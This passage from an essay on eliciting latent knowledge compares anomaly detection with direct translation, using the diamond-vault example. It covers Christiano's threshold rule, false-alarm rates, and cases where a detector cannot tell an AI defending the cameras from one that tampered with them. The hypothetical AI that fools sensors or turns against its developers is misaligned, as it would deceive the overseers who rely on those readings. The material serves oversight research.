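Suppose the camera shows an undisturbed diamond on every trusted night. A coarse explanation is that light from a diamond-shaped object reaches the camera. A more detailed explanation is that light from this particular lamp reflects off this particular arrangement of atoms. Both are true of every trusted night, but they classify new nights differently.

| What happens on the new night | Coarse explanation | Fine explanation |
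|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Same reason | Same reason |
| A guard replaces the lamp | Same reason | Different reason |
| A thief leaves a fake | Same reason | Different reason |

We miss the theft with the coarse explanation and raise a false alarm about the lamp with the fine one. With enough detail, every new night would differ from the trusted ones in some way. We want something in between, such as "light reflects off the same stable arrangement of atoms from one frame to the next". But we can tell this is the right level only because we already know the diamond matters and the lamp doesn't.

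The same problem affects Christiano's rule. Suppose "the diamond stays put" accounts for 99.5% of the effect, tampering accounts for 0.5%, and *ε* is 1%. The rule flags only tampering. Without changing the network or the vault, we can divide "the diamond stays put" into 199 more specific mechanisms, one for each kind of lighting, each accounting for 0.5%. If we leave out any one of these, the remaining mechanisms still explain 99.5% of the effect, so the rule now flags a forecast that depends on any of them.

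Christiano recognizes this and gives the example of a billion different types of object permanence. One remedy is to choose a smaller *ε*. But *ε* has to stay above the share of trusted cases that involve tampering, so this works only if tampering is rarer in those cases than each harmless mechanism. Another remedy is to have the AI propose plans that keep the diamond safe for the usual mix of reasons. He also says the method depends crucially on how we may divide an explanation. The parts should be like the terms of a sum, not an arbitrary sorting of cases into good and bad.

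### Whether "reason" is better defined than "knows"

The threshold objection applies to reasons too, since someone has to decide whether a 92% normal explanation is good enough. But some of the thresholds are easier to justify. The right *ε* depends on how often tampering contributes to the trusted cases, which is a matter of fact even if nobody knows the exact figure. The threshold for the final alarm depends on what miss rate the owner will tolerate, and the owner can choose that without defining what it means to know something. Roger and colleagues aimed to miss 5% of fake positives. They estimated the cut-off by fitting two bell curves to the unlabelled scores, and their two best probes missed 3.8% and 3.5%.

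The observer objection is harder to avoid. In Keenan and colleagues' method, the user chooses the trusted examples, the measure of correlation and the way to combine the results. For image classifiers, averaging the correlations within each class and taking the highest average worked better, because a normal picture of an aeroplane needs to resemble only other aeroplanes. This is sensible, but it relies on an assumption about which examples should share a mechanism. People who make different choices may disagree about whether an output is anomalous, just as people with different decoders may disagree about what a network knows.

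Once someone has made these choices, the anomaly score is exact, just as usable information is exact once someone has chosen the decoders. But computing an anomaly score requires only trusted cases and the model's own output, while measuring usable information requires the true answers.

The biggest advantage is that nobody has to translate the predictor's concepts. One predictor might treat lasting objects as basic while another simulates atoms and photons, so a direct translator would have to interpret each one differently. An anomaly detector needs to find how each network normally arrives at its forecast, but not which of its internal states means "diamond", so it doesn't have to choose between Quine's rival translations. The hard part is instead setting a standard of sameness that separates the differences that matter to people from those that don't.

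Judging a forecast by the reason it occurs also settles how to treat information that a predictor contains but doesn't use, which the word "knows" leaves open. Predictor B contained a readable trace of the theft but didn't use it, so its forecast occurs for the usual reason and the detector raises no alarm, even though the owner would have wanted one. Predictor A used a masked record of the theft, so an ideal detector would raise the alarm.

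Researchers may still need to determine what a model believes when they choose test cases. In one of Christiano's examples, a language model writes a story in which a character answers a question wrongly. The model might not know the answer, or it might "think" the character doesn't. To label the case, researchers would have to know which explanation is correct. Backdoors avoid this problem because researchers know which inputs contain the trigger.

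### What an alarm leaves out

The owner would learn from a direct translator that the diamond is gone, but would learn from an alarm only that the forecast has an unusual cause, which could be a theft, a broken sensor or a new lamp. This may be enough for safety under Christiano and colleagues' argument for narrow elicitation, because overseers mainly need to know whether the normal explanation is false. If a kidnapper has replaced someone with a lookalike, Christiano and colleagues would even accept "it just happened by chance" as the reason the person on camera looks the same as yesterday.

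How much false alarms harm the owner depends on what other plans are available. Suppose 20 of 1,000 plans involve tampering, and a detector flags 95% of these and 5% of the rest. It flags 19 bad plans and 49 harmless ones, so most alarms are false. If the owner rejects every flagged plan, 932 remain and only one of them is bad. That works well if any of the remaining plans would do, but not if the only plan that would stop tonight's robber is one of the 49 harmless ones rejected.

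That could easily happen, because a new threat may need a new response. If nobody tried to rob the vault on the trusted nights, a detector might flag an ingenious defence as readily as tampering. In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's post, the user Vaniver argued that in the typical important case, we want something done for an unusual reason.

Christiano considers this a more serious problem than the occasional false alarm on an ordinary night. He points out that an AI could still use methods no human understands, as long as the diamond appears on camera for the same reason as before. For some purposes, such as catching an AI that turns against its developers, flagging and examining every unfamiliar situation may be acceptable. But he thinks a solution to ELK must handle unfamiliar situations.

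Christiano's proposed repair uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. On trusted nights, both give normal readings because the diamond is safe. If we trace the causes of the two readings backwards, they first meet at the diamond. The same is true when a clever defence stops a robber, since the defence affects both sensors by keeping the diamond safe. If a robber tampers with both sensors, the causes meet at the robber instead. A detector based only on where the causes meet could accept the defence and flag the tampering. Christiano thought this looked plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but set it aside until ARC knew more about how explanations would work.

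Roger and colleagues' idea of looking for traces of failed tampering has a similar difficulty when someone other than the AI attacks the sensors. If an AI defending the cameras against a thief had done slightly worse, one camera would have shown a false picture, and an AI tampering with the cameras itself could have left the same evidence if it had done slightly worse. A detector that relies on such evidence may not be able to distinguish an AI that protects the cameras from one that has compromised them.
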